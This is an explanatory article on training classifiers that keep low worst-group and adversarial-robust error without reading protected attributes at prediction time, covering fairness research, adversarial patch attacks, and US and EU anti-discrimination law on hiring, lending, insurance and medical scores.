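# Robust classifiers that do not read group membership at prediction time

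## Group error, attacks, and the three points where group labels can enter

A classifier is a rule that takes in a description of a case and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "will repay" or "will default" for a loan application, or "stop sign" or "hydrant" for a photograph. A robust group-blind classifier should make few errors in every group of cases that matters, including when an attacker tampers with its inputs. It does not receive a case's group when it makes its prediction. This restriction comes up most often where the groups follow a protected attribute, a personal characteristic such as race, sex or age whose use in decisions the law restricts.

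### Average error and worst-group error

The builder of a classifier usually starts with a collection of correctly labeled examples. In training, a learning algorithm, or learner, uses these examples to produce a rule. In prediction, that rule assigns a label to a new, unlabeled case. The set of rules from which the learner picks or builds its classifier is called the hypothesis class. A very small hypothesis class for lending is "approve everyone whose credit score is above t", with one rule for each value of t. A neural network of a given shape is a far larger class, with one rule for each setting of what may be millions of numerical weights.

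Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard way to choose among these rules. The learner takes the rule h in the class H that has the lowest average error on the n training examples, where x stands for the description of a case and y for its correct label:

minimise over h in H: (1/n) × (number of examples i with h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ)

Neural-network training replaces the plain count of mistakes with a smoother penalty, called a loss, but it still minimises an average.

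Average error weights each group by its size, so small groups count for little. For example, a population of 10,000 people might include a minority of 500, or 5%. Rule A makes no mistakes in the majority but misclassifies 100 people in the minority, so its overall error is 1% and its minority error is 20%. Rule B misclassifies 2% of each group, or 200 people in total, so its overall error is 2%. ERM selects rule A because it makes half as many mistakes. Rule B is better on worst-group error, the error rate in the group where the classifier does worst, which is 20% for A and 2% for B.

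If a group makes up a share p of the data, its error rate can be as high as the overall error divided by p. With an overall error of 1%, the group's error rate can reach 20% if its share is 5%, and 100% if its share is 1%.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports gaps of this size in image classifiers trained by ERM on two collections of photographs. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. On new pictures, the classifier was 97.3% accurate on average and 60.0% accurate in its worst group. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Average accuracy was 94.8%, but accuracy in the worst group was 41.1%, which is worse than chance. The gaps appeared only on new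 pictures, since the same classifiers were at least 99.9% accurate in every group on the training pictures.

A case with higher stakes comes from the British police, who search a national database of custody photographs for the faces of unknown suspects. The official *Summary* (2025) of a test of the search software puts the database at about 19 million images and the traffic at around 25,000 searches a month. The test itself is in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory, which is the UK's measurement institute, searched for pictures of 401 volunteers in a reference set of about 180,000 images. When the person was absent from the reference set, any match was a false positive. With the software's match threshold at 0.8, this happened in 2.7% of such searches overall, and the groups differed widely:

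| Person in the searched photograph | False positives at threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% |
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The figure for Black people is itself an average over two very different groups, and a tester who had split the results by ethnicity alone would have put the worst-group error at 5.5%. Worst-group error thus depends on which groups someone thought to name. It depends on the kind of error as well. At the stricter threshold of 0.9 the software produced no false positives for anyone, but it now failed to find people who were in the reference set, and it failed most often for Black men: 17.0% of searches, against 8.1% overall. (The difference between Black men and Black women on this measure narrowly missed statistical significance.)

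The Home Office responded by buying a new algorithm, which it said could be used at settings without significant variation between groups. The problem seems to have persisted. In November 2026 the police inspectorate still found that the algorithm was more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian. The problem also extends beyond Britain. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports persistent differences between demographic groups in the latest face-recognition tests by the US standards institute NIST.

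### Attacks and robust loss

An attacker can also cause errors by altering an input, and a sticker is enough to do it. Brown and colleagues introduced this method in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They computed a small, garish image that anyone can print and place in a scene, and that makes a classifier ignore everything else and return a label the attacker has chosen. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reproduces their best-known demonstration, in which a classifier labels a banana as a toaster once the patch lies next to it. Such a patch on a road sign could pass for ordinary vandalism, since people are used to seeing stickers on signs and seldom remove them.

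Robustness to an attack is defined relative to a perturbation set, which is the set of altered versions of an input that an attacker may submit in its place. The letter k stands for the size of this set. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) gives a typical definition for patch attacks, in which the attacker knows the model completely and can change the pixels in one square of limited size, anywhere in the image, to any values. This makes k enormous. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a square of 32 by 32 pixels fits in 37,249 positions, and for each position the number of ways to colour the square has about 7,400 digits.

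Robust loss is the share of examples for which at least one allowed alteration makes the classifier wrong. Writing U(x) for the perturbation set of x,

robust loss of h = probability that h(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in U(x)

Suppose a classifier misclassifies 3 of 100 unmodified images, and 20 of the others could each be misclassified if some patch were added. If the unmodified image counts as one of the allowed versions, as it normally does, the robust loss is 23%.

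The word "some" in the definition matters because the robust loss can be far higher than the error averaged over all alterations. Suppose k is 1,000 and, for every image, exactly one of the thousand alterations fools the classifier. The average error is 0.1%, but the robust loss is 100%, because an attacker who can try all thousand will find the one that works. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2024), in *Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning using ERM*, call this an asymmetry because the learner has to get every perturbation right, while the attacker needs only one success.

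Robust loss is still an average over examples, so, like ordinary error, it can be low even when the classifier serves one group badly. Equal accuracy on unaltered inputs does not guarantee equal robustness either, because one group's inputs may lie closer to the decision boundary, where a smaller alteration causes an error. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) call this robustness bias in *Fairness Through Robustness*. They tested neural networks on two datasets of object photographs and two of faces, and in almost all cases found subgroups that were less robust than the rest, some of them defined by race or gender. They also found the bias hard to measure in deep networks, so their results are better evidence that such differences are common than of their exact size.

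Worst-group robust loss combines these two ideas. It is the highest of the robust losses computed separately for each group. A low value means that no listed group is easy to attack with the alterations that the perturbation set allows.

### Training, checking and prediction

Computing worst-group error requires group labels, which record the group each example belongs to. It is still reasonable to ask for low worst-group error from a classifier that has no access to group membership at prediction time, because group labels can enter at three separate points.

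In training, the learner can receive triples (x, y, g), where g is the group, instead of the usual pairs (x, y). It can use g to detect that a candidate rule does badly in one group and switch to another, as from A to B in the example above. The resulting rule can still be a function of x alone. Sagawa and colleagues know the group of every training example but do not assume that they will observe it at prediction time, "so the model cannot use g directly".

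To check a classifier, someone runs it on examples with known answers and sorts the mistakes by group. The National Physical Laboratory did this using the ethnicity and gender that its volunteers had stated. Developers also check this way, often while still working on a classifier, by comparing several versions and keeping the one with the lowest worst-group error. This tuning falls between checking and training because the labels influence which version is kept, so some benchmark tables list it separately. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), for instance, has separate marks for methods that use no group labels, methods that use them only for tuning and for deciding when to stop training, and methods that train on them.

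At prediction, a group-aware classifier either receives g along with x or runs a test on x to determine group membership, and its output depends on that membership. For example, a lender might apply one credit-score cutoff to women and another to men.

A group-blind classifier does not receive group membership at the third point, prediction, but its builder may use group labels at the first two. The term appears in Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, which describes methods that use the protected characteristic during training and withhold it from the finished model. The learner takes in n triples (x, y, g) and returns a function from x to y, whereas a group-aware method would return a function from (x, g) to y. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*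 (2024) makes the same distinction and adds that training without group labels is a very different problem, since the builder may then have to infer the missing attribute.

A group-blind classifier can still use any proxies in the description x. Proxies are permitted features that partly reveal a protected attribute, as hair length does for sex.

### Two reasons to do without membership at prediction

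In work first circulated in 2023, Ahmadi and colleagues combine these ideas by asking whether one can train a single predictor to have low robust loss on every group in a possibly large collection. "Agnostic" in their title means that they do not assume the hypothesis class contains a rule with zero robust loss. Their learner adds a loop over the groups to a method for training against attacks, and it needs group labels during training. The predictor it produces does not use group membership, a property they call essential when the groups are protected features.

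The tradeoff is that their bound for each group is weaker. They compare every group's robust loss with the lowest worst-group robust loss that any single rule in the class achieves. Multi-group learning, which Rothblum and Yona (2021) study without attackers in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, instead compares each group's loss with that of the best rule for that group alone. This can give a much stronger guarantee to a group that is easy to classify.

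Ahmadi and colleagues give two reasons for accepting the weaker one. Reading membership may be improper, as when the groups are races or sexes, or membership may be unknown when the classifier has to predict. Their example of the second is a classifier for street scenes that should be robust on both stop signs and hydrants. If those are the two groups, knowing a picture's group is the same as knowing the answer, so the classifier can't require the group as an input.

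The second reason applies to more cases than the street example might suggest, because researchers often define groups partly by the correct label, which is unavailable at prediction time whatever the law allows. The worst group in Waterbirds is one of four combinations of bird type and background, so placing a picture in "waterbirds on land" requires knowing which type of bird it shows. More recent work also defines groups this way. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) splits its test data into four groups by one attribute and the true label, and reports the lowest of the four group accuracies.

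Group membership can also be unknown because nobody has recorded it. Police run a face search because they do not know who is in the picture, so they have no self-declared ethnicity to enter. An operator could guess ethnicity from the image, but guessing would introduce its own errors and would involve a protected attribute.

A bank, by contrast, may well have an applicant's sex or age on file, and a classifier could easily read either. The obstacle is a rule about permitted use, and that rule varies from place to place. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) points out that "protected" is a legal term whose coverage varies by country and by field, for example between housing and hiring, although researchers often treat it as a synonym for "sensitive" or "demographic". The bank's case for a group-blind classifier therefore depends on what the law governing its lending allows.

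## Deciding whether the law lets the classifier read the attribute

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, using a neutral rule that disadvantages one protected group more than others. A lender that demands a higher credit score from women than from men is treating them differently. A lender that requires ten years of unbroken employment from every applicant has a neutral rule, but if more women than men have taken time out to raise children, more women will fail it. European law has near equivalents, called direct and indirect discrimination.

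A classifier that reads sex exposes its builder to a claim of disparate treatment, even if the builder added the input to help women. Removing the input addresses that claim but does not prevent disparate impact, which depends on how the decisions affect each group. To measure those effects, the builder may need the same group labels that the classifier is not allowed to read. The law on using the labels can therefore differ between training, checking and prediction, and it also varies with the field and the attribute.

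### Hiring in the United States

Hiring has the clearest rule, because Congress wrote it to address test scores. The rule is in *Unlawful employment practices* (42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2), the core section of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Since 1991, subsection (l) has made it unlawful to adjust job candidates' scores on employment-related tests, set different cutoffs for them, or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

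Congress was ending a practice called race norming. In the 1980s, public employment offices gave jobseekers a general aptitude test and reported each score to employers as a percentile within the jobseeker's own racial group. Suppose a raw score of 300 beats 70% of Black test-takers and 45% of white ones. The office would report a Black applicant with that score as a 70 and a white applicant with the same score as a 45. An employer that interviewed everyone above 60 would interview only the Black applicant. This is the simplest form of group-aware classifier, one test with a separate cutoff for each group.

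It is less certain that every hiring model counts as a test. A scored questionnaire surely does, but a program that ranks CVs may not. Even if a model is not a test, the rest of the statute leaves little room for it to use one of the five attributes. Subsection (a) forbids an employer to turn someone away because of one of them. Under subsection (m), an employer violates the statute if the attribute was a motivating factor for an employment practice, even if other factors also motivated it. A model with 400 inputs, one of them race, would be hard to defend under this standard, however small the weight on race. Showing that race made the model more accurate would not help, because business necessity is no defence to a claim of intentional discrimination.

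The law allows exceptions for sex, religion and national origin, but not for race or colour. An employer may select on sex where it is a genuine qualification reasonably necessary to the business. Courts have also allowed some physical tests to use different cutoffs for men and women. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a male FBI trainee did 29 push-ups when men needed 30 and women 14. A federal appeals court held that such standards can be lawful if they reflect physiological differences and burden both sexes equally. That reasoning probably does not apply to a test of reading or coding.

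Title VII also covers disparate impact, under subsection (k). If the claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity, the employer must show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. The claimant can also win by showing that an acceptable alternative exists and that the employer refuses to adopt it. Normally the claimant must identify which part of the selection process causes the disparity. If the parts can't be separated, the whole process counts as one practice, and a neural network is an obvious candidate for this treatment.

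An employer therefore has good reason to check a hiring model group by group before anyone sues. Subsection (l) does not prohibit this, because counting errors by group changes nobody's result. Federal agencies have lost interest in disparate-impact claims since an executive order of April 2025 made it policy to eliminate such liability as far as possible. But an executive order cannot repeal subsection (k), and rejected applicants can still sue under it.

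### Lending in the United States

A bank that has an applicant's sex and age on file faces different rules for each. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that now include race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sets out the detailed rules in Regulation B. Section 1002.6 of that regulation, *Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, forbids lenders to consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, so the bank's classifier may not use sex.

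A scoring system may use age if it is empirically derived and statistically sound and does not count age against applicants who are 62 or older. For example, if it gives 10 points to applicants in their twenties and 25 to those aged 30 to 61, it must give at least 25 to those who are 62 or older.

The CFPB's commentary describes a lawful group-aware classifier. A lender may use one scorecard for applicants in their twenties or younger and another for everyone else, each built on the attributes that predict repayment in that age range. Because the second scorecard covers a wide age range that includes the elderly, the system does not legally count as scoring age. If the lender used a separate scorecard for people over 62, the system would count as scoring age, and the lender would have to make sure that the scorecard did not disadvantage them as a class. The rules are stricter for a loan officer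 who decides by judgement. The officer may consider age only as it bears on a specific element of creditworthiness, such as whether the applicant's income will last until the loan is repaid.

Many lenders lack the labels they need to check for race or sex, because Regulation B generally bars them from asking for this information. Mortgage lenders, however, must collect race and sex for monitoring, and any lender may collect such data for a self-test, a study designed to test its own compliance. Data that a lender may hold only for a self-test must not enter its evaluation of creditworthiness, so reusing those labels to train a scoring model would be a considerable risk.

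#### The rule of April 2026

Until 2026, Regulation B also provided for disparate-impact liability, which it called the "effects test". The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April and in force since 21 July, replaced that provision with a statement that ECOA does not authorise such liability.

The argument for the change rests on the wording of the statutes. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The Court gave central importance to the act's phrase about otherwise making a home "unavailable", which refers to an action's consequences rather than anyone's motive. Title VII has similar language, but ECOA only forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" the listed attributes, and the old effects test rested on congressional committee reports from the 1970s.

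Opponents of the rule pointed out that the Court had also found disparate-impact liability in section 805 of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans and, like ECOA, has no language about effects. The CFPB replied that section 805 contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if the section covered only disparate treatment, and that ECOA has no such exemption. The objection still seems serious, because section 805 is close to ECOA in wording and subject.

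Before the change, by the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts had found disparate-impact liability under ECOA and two more had assumed it without deciding. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. No court appears to have ruled on the new rule yet, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations challenged the rule in federal court on 29 October (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Theirs is the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. In the meantime, ECOA protects lenders that rely in good faith on an official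 CFPB rule, even if a court later strikes it down.

#### What remains

Lenders still face considerable liability under the new rule. Under the revised commentary, using a neutral criterion is still disparate treatment if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic. For example, a lender can't replace race with a postcode chosen to stand in for it. Mortgage lenders also remain subject to the Fair Housing Act and the *Inclusive Communities* ruling under that Act.

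Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped pursuing disparate impact claims.

Some states are moving the other way. On 17 September, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in lending, employment and other fields (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey had gone further in December 2025 with a detailed disparate-impact regulation that covers hiring, housing and home lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association, a national trade group, sued to block the regulation on 3 September 2026.

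Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, describes the lenders' complaint the day after it was filed, before any judge had ruled on it. The lenders say that the regulation covers ordinary tools such as credit history and minimum income requirements, lets claimants rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and requires a home lender to prove that no less discriminatory method would have worked. They argue that the surest way to avoid liability is to make race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids.

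These are one side's allegations, but anyone building a credit model faces the conflict they describe. The lender may face a state claim of disparate impact if the model ignores group outcomes, and may face a federal claim of disparate treatment if the model reads race to equalize them. Training a classifier with group labels but not letting it read them at prediction time is an attempt to avoid both claims.

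### The European Union

In Europe, a builder may need permission even to hold the labels. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The exceptions include explicit consent and processing under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

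Article 4a of the AI Act is such a law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) inserted it with effect from 27 July 2026, in place of a narrower provision for providers of high-risk systems. Providers are the organisations that develop a system or have it developed, and the high-risk systems include most of those for hiring and for scoring people's credit. A provider of such a system may now "exceptionally" process special categories as far as this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if it also meets six conditions:

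- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The provider limits re-use of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls that the provider documents.
- The data do not pass to other parties, and other parties have no access to them.
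- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have achieved the aim.

Together, these conditions limit the use of group labels to a temporary task on a closed dataset, and training a group-blind classifier can be such a task. A provider that has tried synthetic records and found them inadequate would have a fair case for strict necessity. The provider can delete the group labels after training because the classifier doesn't need them to make predictions. Checking the classifier's errors by group also fits the conditions, since the labels aren't needed once the errors are counted.

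A group-aware classifier needs the ethnicity of every new applicant for as long as it runs, so the correction never finishes and the point at which the data must be deleted never arrives. If a bank runs a scoring model on another company's servers, it also sends that company each applicant's ethnicity. The provider could argue that separate cutoffs are themselves the correction and that it deletes each applicant's data after the decision, and the wording of Article 4a does not clearly exclude this. But the GDPR separately restricts fully automated decisions based on special categories, and a stricter cutoff for one ethnic group would normally be direct discrimination under EU equality law, which Article 4a does not relax.

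Because of the deletion condition, a provider that retrains its model a year later has to obtain the labels again and justify their use again. The ban on access by other parties also makes it awkward to bring in an outside auditor.

The second paragraph of Article 4a extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. A bank that bought its scoring model can now rely on this permission to check the model for ethnic bias. The bias must be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination, and all the conditions above apply. The European Union gives the example of risk-scoring tools for public permits, where bias can keep some groups from a public service. The second paragraph creates no duty to look for bias.

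#### Sex in insurance prices

Sex is not a special category of data, so a European insurer can hold and analyse it under the ordinary data protection rules. However, the insurer may not use it to set an individual's price. A 2004 directive on equal treatment in goods and services set this rule but let member states opt out where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium opted out for life insurance, and the consumer association Test-Achats challenged the Belgian law. On 1 March 2011 the EU's Court of Justice held that an opt-out with no time limit was incompatible with equal treatment of men and women, and declared it invalid from 21 December 2012.

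US lending law makes sound statistics a condition for using age, but after *Test-Achats*, EU insurers may not charge men and women different individual premiums, however good their statistics are. The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling still let insurers use sex in calculations for the whole pool of customers, such as how much to hold in reserve. Insurers may also price on factors that correlate with sex, such as the size of a car's engine, if they are true risk factors in their own right. The Commission's position is close to the idea of a group-blind classifier, because the people who build the pricing system can use sex but the formula that prices a customer does not include it.

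### Fields where the classifier may read the attribute

Medical risk scores openly use protected attributes. The American Heart Association's 2023 PREVENT equations, which estimate the risk of heart disease, have separate versions for men and women but leave out race. QRISK3, a British score for the same purpose, also has separate versions for men and women, and it includes ethnicity as an input. The US has no clinical counterpart to the ban on adjusted test scores. A 2024 federal rule under the Affordable Care Act required health-care organisations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools with inputs such as race or sex, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. This implies that some of these tools are lawful.

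This is probably partly because a doctor estimating a patient's risk is not choosing between patients. If men and women with the same blood pressure have different risks, a score that ignores sex gives both a worse estimate. Race is more contested, and doctors have removed it from some scores without a legal ban. The standard US equation for kidney function, for example, dropped race in 2021 and kept age and sex.

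In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from accuracy in a criminal case. It allowed a sentencing judge to consider COMPAS, a commercial score of reoffending risk that takes sex into account. Eric Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. The court reasoned that because men and women reoffend at different rates, including sex made the score more accurate, which served both defendants and the justice system. It also found no proof that the judge had relied on sex in sentencing him.

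*Loomis* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. It binds only Wisconsin courts, and the defendant had not brought an equal protection claim, against which a classification by sex would have been hardest to defend. The parties could not agree on how COMPAS used sex, because the formula was a trade secret. The court also required that the score never determine a sentence. The ruling gives little support for using race, which US courts review far more strictly than sex.

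### Whether training on group labels is already disparate treatment

A group-blind classifier trained with group labels passes any test based only on its inputs. Lawyers dispute whether using the labels to choose the rule is disparate treatment. No US appeals court appears to have decided this for a machine-learned model, so both sides argue from the statutes and cases about written exams.

The best argument that such training is lawful is that two applicants with the same description x get the same answer, whatever their race. Changing the race recorded in an applicant's file does not change the answer. The group labels used in training describe people in old data, and the learner makes no decisions about those people.

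The nearest precedent is *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999). After years of litigation over discriminatory police examinations, the county gave candidates a test with 25 sections but counted only nine, chosen partly because that combination reduced the racial gap in scores. When some unsuccessful candidates sued, a federal appeals court held that designing a test with race in mind was not intentional discrimination, and that the county had not broken the ban on adjusted scores because it had marked everyone on the same nine sections. A learner does much the same thing when it uses g to pick one rule from a class and then applies that rule to everyone.

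The structure of Title VII supports the same conclusion. The 1991 act that added the ban on adjusted scores also wrote disparate-impact liability into the statute, including liability for refusing an acceptable alternative. Employers can't compare the impact of alternatives without sorting results by group. It would be odd for Congress to make employers liable for refusing a better alternative while forbidding the comparison needed to find it.

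The opposing argument starts from the qualified applicants who would have been accepted if the learner had not looked at race. In the example with 10,000 people, switching from rule A to rule B cuts the minority's errors from 100 to 10 and raises the majority's from zero to 190. If these are hiring rules, some of those 190 are qualified people whom rule B rejects. The choice of a model is arguably an employment practice in which race was a motivating factor. Since *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), it has also been clear that members of a majority group face no higher burden of proof than anyone else.

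Such a claim succeeded in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates would have been promoted. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing it would be liable for disparate impact if it used the results. The Court added that an employer may still consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

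In lending, critics can now cite the regulator's own reasoning. The CFPB rejected disparate-impact liability partly because it may lead lenders to consider prohibited characteristics when they develop policies, which the CFPB regards as contrary to ECOA's purposes. Training on group labels appears to be an example. Opponents replied that the CFPB had given no example of the liability having this effect, and that credit is not zero-sum, because a lender can approve one more applicant without refusing another. The number of loans is indeed not fixed, but the move from rule A to rule B shows that the choice of rule can still lead a lender to refuse some people it would otherwise have approved.

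The case for permission seems stronger in hiring than in lending. An employer can cite *Hayden* and the disparate-impact liability in the statute itself. A consumer lender can no longer find equivalent support in Regulation B, though a mortgage lender can still cite the Fair Housing Act and some lenders can cite state law.

The details of the training probably matter too. A builder who compares several finished models and keeps the one with the lowest worst-group error is doing something close to what Nassau County did. A learner that weights each training example by race is further from that case, even if the resulting rule is the same. Using group labels to reduce errors is easier to defend than using them to equalise the number of people selected from each group, which looks more like a quota. It is also safer to settle on a rule before anyone applies than to replace it after seeing who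 passed, as New Haven did.

Lipton and colleagues object that a learning algorithm given group membership during training can still use proxies to treat the groups differently. If a builder intended that result, the CFPB's commentary on proxies would apply directly.

The table gives the legal position as of early December 2026. "Disputed" means that the statutes do not settle the point and no appeals court appears to have ruled on it in a case involving a trained model.

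| Field and attribute | Training | Checking | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hiring: race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Disputed, with a fairly good case for permission | Yes | No, with narrow exceptions for sex, religion and national origin |
| US lending: race, colour, religion, national origin, sex | Disputed, and riskier since the April 2026 rule | Yes, with self-test or mortgage monitoring data | No |
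| US lending: age | Yes, in a statistically sound scoring system | Yes | Yes, if age never counts against people aged 62 or over |
| EU: special categories such as ethnicity or religion | Yes, if strictly necessary to correct bias, with deletion afterwards | Yes, on the same conditions | Generally no; Article 4a is a poor fit for a permanent input |
| EU insurance: sex | Yes, for calculations about the whole pool | Yes | No, for individual premiums and benefits |
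| US medical risk scores: sex, age, sometimes race | Generally yes | Yes | Generally yes, with efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination |
| Sentencing risk scores in Wisconsin: sex | Yes, under *Loomis* | Yes | Yes, if the score does not determine the sentence |

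## Deciding whether leaving the attribute out serves its purpose

A hospital is allowed to give a classifier its patients' sex or race, and a US lender is allowed to give one its applicants' ages. When builders have this choice, leaving the attribute out should benefit somebody. Builders who must leave it out still need to know the side effects, because a ban can change who gets a loan and at what price.

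### The case for leaving it out

The simplest argument for leaving the attribute out is equal formal treatment. Many people value a rule that ignores race or sex, whatever its effect on error rates.

Privacy is another reason to leave the attribute out, since a group-aware classifier needs it from everyone it classifies. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, point to medical scores that use a patient's AIDS diagnosis or sexual practices, which could harm the patient if leaked. They argue that people who provide such information should at least get a more accurate prediction in return. Otherwise their best strategy is to misreport the information or withhold it. In one of the models they tested, men recorded as neither Black nor white would have cut their error rate by 5.6 percentage points by reporting a different race. Self-reported group membership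 also gives an attacker one more input to alter, which matters for a classifier meant to withstand attacks.

Some categories are also too unreliable to build into a formula. A Brazilian consensus statement on kidney testing, *Estimated glomerular filtration rate in clinical practice*, notes that a race term does not account for people who identify as multiracial, who decline to answer, or whose race someone else has judged by their skin tone or hair. Suriyakumar and colleagues add that race in a medical score can act as a "smoke screen" by attributing a health difference to a fixed trait when the cause may be poverty or poor care, which makes the cause easier to ignore.

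Even if a model does not use race to make predictions, Suriyakumar and colleagues want hospitals to collect it so that they can check their models. They also want hospitals to tell patients that this is why they collect it.

### How different treatment returns through proxies

None of these arguments shows that a blind classifier treats the protected group better. Lipton and colleagues doubted that it does when the learner uses the attribute only in training and aims to equalise selection rates. One measure of success is the disadvantaged group's selection rate divided by the other group's, which is 100% when both groups are selected at the same rate.

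Their first result concerns features that reveal the group completely. Suppose r(x) returns an applicant's sex from the rest of the file. Then for any group-aware classifier f(x, g), the group-blind classifier f(x, r(x)) makes exactly the same decisions. A powerful enough learner will find this group-blind version if it serves the training objective, so a lender could end up with separate cutoffs for men and women in a model that has no input for sex. Lipton and colleagues think the group-blind version deserves as much legal suspicion as the original. They also identify a bad incentive to add features that predict sex but are irrelevant to the prediction task, because these can make such a learner work better.

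Their second result is that when features reveal the group only in part, as they usually do, the learner favours people who look typical of the disadvantaged group. They simulated 2,000 job applicants. The women had 5 years of experience on average and the men 11, and the women tended to have longer hair. Past hiring had depended on experience alone, with the chance of being hired passing 50% at about ten years. A learner designed by Zafar and colleagues nearly equalised the hiring rates by rewarding long hair. Several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience lost jobs they would have got under the old practice, and several long-haired men with too little experience were hired.

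The same thing happened with about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at almost the same rate, so Lipton and colleagues added a bias by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections. Other features, such as country and field of interest, predicted gender only slightly better than chance. The same learner turned 43 acceptances into rejections, and 5 of those applicants were women whose files resembled the men's.

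Later theory suggests that any blind method with this goal will behave similarly. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, build on a result by Divol and Gaucher about predicting a number, such as a grade, when the predictions must have the same distribution in two groups. The most accurate blind predictor uses the ordinary prediction for x together with a second quantity:

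Δ(x) = P(group 1 given x) / p₁ − P(group 2 given x) / p₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the groups' shares of the population. If the groups are equally large and someone has an 80% chance of belonging to group 1 given their features, Δ is 0.8/0.5 − 0.2/0.5 = 1.2. If someone's features give no information about their group, Δ is zero. Two people with the same expected grade can therefore receive different predictions because one of them looks more like a member of group 1.

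Lipton and colleagues' third result is about accuracy. Suppose a college must admit a fixed share of each group. The most accurate method is to admit the applicants in each group who are most likely to succeed, which means setting a separate cutoff for each group. A blind rule that admits the same shares can be equally accurate only if it picks the same people. Otherwise, it passes over someone for a less promising member of the same group.

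On the admissions data, the blind learner could raise the ratio from 71.4% to at most 77.6%. Separate cutoffs reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and about 100% when accuracy fell by less than one further percentage point. The results on five public datasets varied more. In a task of predicting high incomes, the blind learner left the ratio at 29%, slightly below where it started, while separate cutoffs reached 52.9% at the same accuracy. In a marketing task, the blind learner achieved parity by itself. Lipton and colleagues tested only one blind learner, which uses approximations, so some of these gaps may be due to that method's weaknesses. The theorem doesn't depend on the method, but it assumes that the group-aware rule has access to everyone's true chance of success.

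### What carries over to worst-group error

Lowering worst-group error is a different goal from equalising selection rates, and Lipton and colleagues say that their results do not directly apply to some other fairness criteria. The result about features that fully reveal the group still applies, because it holds for any objective. If x reveals the group and the hypothesis class is rich enough, a blind classifier can protect each group as well as a group-aware one.

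The hair-length problem applies only in part to learners that minimise worst-group error. In the simulation, experience predicted hiring in the same way for men and women. A cutoff at about ten years is therefore the most accurate rule for both groups, and such a learner gains nothing by using hair length. Using it would help if experience predicted outcomes differently for men and women. Suppose women with three years of experience repay loans as reliably as men with five. A blind learner trained to reduce errors among women might then use hair length as a proxy for gender, and short-haired women would again be at a disadvantage.

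Only a weaker version of the theorem about accuracy carries over to worst-group error, because the theorem holds selection rates fixed. A group-aware learner can always ignore the attribute, so its lowest achievable worst-group error is never higher than a blind learner's, and sometimes no blind rule can get close to it. However, real learners may not reach that minimum, and reading the attribute can then leave a group worse off.

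### Credit models with and without sex

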